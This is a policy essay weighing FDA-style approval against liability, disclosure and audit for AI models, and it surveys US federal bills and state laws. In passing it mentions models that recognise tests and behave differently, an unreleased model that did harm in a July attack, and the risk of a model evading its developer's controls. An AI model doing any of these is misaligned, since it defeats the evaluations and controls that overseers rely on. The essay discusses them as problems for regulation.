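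In drug approval, the applicant bears the burden of proof. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, so the applicant has a strong reason to resolve the doubt. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, doubt favours the developer of a new AI model.

The FDA judges a drug for a stated use. A chemotherapy drug that damages patients' blood may be acceptable for treating a fatal cancer but not a headache. This weighing of harm against benefit resembles the last step of the proportionality test, and reviewers can do it only because they know what the drug is for.

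Even large trials can miss rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the true rate below about one in 1,000, which still allows 1,000 cases among a million users. The FDA therefore keeps the power after approval to inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, require further trials, change the warnings on the label and take the drug off the market. This follow-up is weaker than the review before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

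### What a veto adds to testing

Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many rules require only the tests or only the decision. For example, a company that declares its own conformity under the EU's AI Act runs tests, but usually no regulator decides whether it may go ahead. A shop that needs a trading licence must get permission, but it doesn't have to run any tests.

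Combining the two changes how firms behave. A regulator usually wants more certainty than a firm would want before launching a product, so the firm tests more. The regulator needs comparable results, so it sets standards for how firms run trials, and doctors can then read the findings on the label. Most of the cost comes from the trials rather than the final decision.

Approval also gives firms a reason to keep a good reputation with the regulator. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even rich companies depend on the regulator's next decision and benefit from seeming reliable. This incentive might be stronger in AI. OpenAI released three of its leading models between July and November 2026, and a licensing law would have required approval for each. Staff who wondered on 27 June whether to let a misbehaving test continue would have had to consider how the regulator would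 see it.

### What AI lacks

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But customers can train an AI model further or build it into new software, and either can change the risk. A thousand reports about agents that process refunds may therefore reveal little about a coding agent built on the same model.

Drug reviewers also know which harms to test for. They have measured liver damage for decades, and they can estimate how often a given level of harm will occur. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI, or reliable probabilities for the dangers already identified. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests that probe a model for flaws to the bank stress tests done before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that drug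 reviewers do not face when they measure liver damage.

Regulators can easily see that a drug trial is taking place because hospitals, funders and statisticians take part, but a developer can test a model inside its own data centre with few outsiders knowing. Failed drugs mostly do no harm once they are shelved, whereas thieves can steal an unreleased model, and in July OpenAI's unreleased model did harm without being stolen. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs or the data centres that host them.

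Leading AI developers seem easier to monitor than drug makers, because there are few of them and their training runs use so much computing power that cloud providers could notice them. But far more customers turn models into agents, and no profession controls their access to the models as doctors and pharmacists control access to drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, then added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Regulators might likewise learn what to measure from lighter rules for AI, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning from mistakes is a poor plan if the first serious mistake is irreversible. They thought the greatest obstacles were enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk.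 Models have become better at recognising tests since 2024, so the second obstacle has probably grown.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve something harmful, or it can delay or refuse something useful. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that allowed its sale. The harm she prevented was plain to see, but nobody can identify the patients who die while a good drug waits for approval, so a regulator has more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying or refusing a useful one.

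Suppose, using invented figures, that developers want to launch 100 agents in a year. Four are dangerous, and each of the other 96 is worth $2 million a month to its customers. A one-month review stops two of the dangerous agents, and a six-month review stops three.

| | No review | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents released | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Benefits lost to delay | 0 | $192 million | $1,152 million |
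| Total cost if each dangerous agent does $50 million of harm | $200 million | $292 million | $1,202 million |
| Total cost if each does $2 billion of harm | $8,000 million | $4,192 million | $3,152 million |

If the harm is moderate, the burden of even the quick review outweighs its benefit, but if the harm is severe, the slow review is best. The regulator therefore has to know roughly how severe the harm is, which drug reviewers know but AI reviewers don't.

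Choosing the right agents to review matters more than the length of the review. If officials could pick out ten suspicious agents that included all four dangerous ones, a six-month review of those ten would delay only six useful agents, at a cost of 72 million dollars. Including the harm from the one dangerous agent that the review misses, the total in the moderate case would be 122 million dollars, less than with no review. This supports using a threshold if it picks out the dangerous agents, but one based on computing power may not.

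A regulator that took six months to review each model would also often approve models that their makers were ready to replace. GPT-6 Astra, for example, followed GPT-5.6 by eight weeks. A law could set a deadline after which an application counts as approved if the regulator hasn't responded, as the EU's AI Act does for some tests on real people. That would protect applicants from a slow agency, but it would move the burden of proof back to the regulator.

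### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) identifies three serious bills on the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act is the bill closest to drug approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does.

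Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

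The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to forbid fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without human involvement. They consider the draft the strongest of the three but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the duties would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, evaluators might not start routine tests until the end of 2028.

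The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, ten times the figure that triggers extra duties in the EU, and counts later substantial modifications towards the total. Developers that spend more on AI over 36 months fall into higher tiers. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version that relies on independent verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it.

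Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details from Politico, which obtained the text in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

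| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Advanced models | Frontier models, including internal use | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models and their developers |
| Who reviews | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom developers may pay |
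| Government's power | Approval before release | Block models; emergency halts | Block dangerous models | Block models above the 1-billion-dollar or 50-person line |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Some give way |

The bills differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a model without approval stays unreleased, so delay and doubt work against the developer. If officials can only block a release, doubt favours the developer unless the law also requires the developer to prove that it meets a standard. SAFE combines the power to block with mandatory standards. FRONTIER has no binding standards, so officials would have to argue each case.

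Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The objection has some merit, because in June the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market with a letter and would have struggled to prove an imminent billion-dollar risk. The order targeted Anthropic, which therefore had an obvious interest in a narrower power. The draft would supply the published test that the June order lacked, but a test with a lower threshold would protect developers equally well against arbitrary orders.

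Six weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in a public outline. He called for risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, independent testing with a government power to block, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which is an argument for putting the longer period into law.

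### Tests inside the company

In a September letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for independent examination before both internal and external deployment. Of the three congressional bills, only SAFE clearly requires this, so only it would clearly have covered the unreleased model behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

Another bill shows how easily legislators can miss this. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to 20 million dollars a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than 100 million dollars to train and earned their operator at least 500 million dollars in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI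 admitted its part in the breach. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack would probably have fallen outside the bill on both grounds.

### An agent built on an approved model

Suppose the marketplace's payment agent runs on a model that has passed every review in the table. The marketplace connects it to a bank account, raises its limit and removes the clerk who approved large transfers. Under MONITOR, the approval covers the model's release, and the marketplace could make these changes without asking anyone. FRONTIER would count further training towards its threshold, but giving a model a bank login involves no training. Anthropic's draft is even less relevant, because an agent that wires 100,000 dollars to the wrong merchant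 causes far less than a billion dollars in damage.

The SAFE draft would go further by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the agent broke into a supplier's computer while chasing an invoice, the supplier could seek compensation from the model's developer even without a contract between them. The developer would have a reason to care what customers connect to its model. It is less clear who should pay if the marketplace had caused the trouble by removing the clerk.

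Medicine has a similar gap, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never reviewed, and many do. But doctors have a licence, a duty to the patient and reason to fear a lawsuit, while a manager who gives an agent new permissions may have no training in how agents fail. Carpenter and Ezell consider requiring deployers as well as developers to get approval, but note that deployers often lack the expertise, money and information to test a model rigorously. For most payment agents, a limit on each payment would still be more proportionate than an approval requirement for deployers.

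### Disclosure and audit in the states

Several states have passed AI laws that do not require approval before deployment. According to Tam's *United States*, a survey by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. The Illinois bill applied to developers with revenue above $500 million when it passed the state Senate 52 to 5 in May, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

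A developer can satisfy a disclosure law by publishing a weak plan and following it, and a compliance audit may confirm only that the developer kept its own promises. No official reviews the model before deployment or decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The state laws resemble American drug law before the 1930s, when the government acted on products already on sale. They still give outsiders a written promise to compare with what happens, and incident reports supply some of the data a licensing agency would need.

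Companies have pressed Congress for a single set of national rules instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. Trahan's revision overrides only weaker state laws, so a developer might still have to follow several sets of rules.

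None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, overriding a veto would still take about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill.

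### Does the government have the skill?

Critics doubt that officials could judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed federal framework, argues that a rule requiring testing before release binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every new model. An agency without them could approve whatever it receives, which would let unsafe agents through, or let applications pile up, which would delay safe ones.

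This is more manageable than it sounds because there would be few applicants. The institute counts roughly five leading developers, and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A regulator also learns from the applications it receives, as the FDA did. But money and experience would not eliminate evaluation awareness, so an honest regulator might have to refuse some models or approve them only for limited uses.

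Anthropic's draft would let developers pay private evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator hoping for next year's contract may still have a reason to please the developer. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes the view of Bogen, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. This is an argument for combining tests with a veto, as drug law does.

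### Large firms, open models and foreign rivals

Licensing can protect the firms it is meant to control, because a company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb costs that would ruin a small competitor. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, made this complaint about the audits in Illinois. But few of his members probably have $500 million in revenue, so the audits would directly affect few of them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, makes the same point about the federal bill, which bases its duties on heavy spending on AI.

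The reply works less well for a well-funded newcomer that trains a model above the threshold before it has many customers. It would pay the full cost of review just when it could challenge OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which supported the Illinois bill. A government could base fees on revenue, or test the newcomer's model at public expense. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters, which are not yet a bill, would affect more companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that even smaller AI companies would need a charter from a federal authority, although the proposal does not define "AI company".

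Models that cross borders are harder to control. Customs officers can seize unapproved pills, and insurers can refuse to pay for them, but neither check works on an open model from abroad. Strict American rules might also drive some development overseas. Amodei wants tighter controls on the chips and equipment that China can buy, so that American companies have time to be careful. Such controls might slow foreign developers, but they would not affect models that are already public.

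Carpenter and Ezell point to an encouraging precedent in Europe, which once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States but moved towards the stricter American system. A licence that foreign developers needed to reach American customers might have a similar effect. But it would do little about open models that nobody sells, so approval would achieve less as open models catch up.

### Liability instead of approval

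Some critics would drop the review and make companies pay for the harm they cause. A developer knows more about its model than any official, and the prospect of damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Useful products reach customers without delay, and regulators do not have to predict which ones will go wrong. Liability also continues to apply after an agent is released, whatever tools its owner adds, whereas model approval does not.

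Liability works best when the loss is modest, the victim can identify the cause and the company can pay, as when a merchant loses 100,000 dollars to a faulty payment agent. For very large harms the incentive fails, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth 50 billion dollars runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars, but the company's own expected loss is at most 50 million. A precaution that costs 200 million and removes the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society, but the company would lose money on it. Compulsory insurance would help, although insurers would need the probability estimates that regulators lack.

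A country can combine approval with liability. Carpenter and Ezell observe that approval exists alongside other controls in many fields. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not protect the maker from a patient's claim that the warning was inadequate. Amodei's outline would similarly leave compliant companies liable. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harms, with no general exemption, would attach consequences to a licensing regime's other duties, but that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

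A court would also need evidence of what the agent did, and the company usually holds it. Liability alone can therefore reward a firm for keeping poor records, as Reed and colleagues warn. Mandatory logs and incident reports would remove that advantage and would cost far less than a federal review of every agent.
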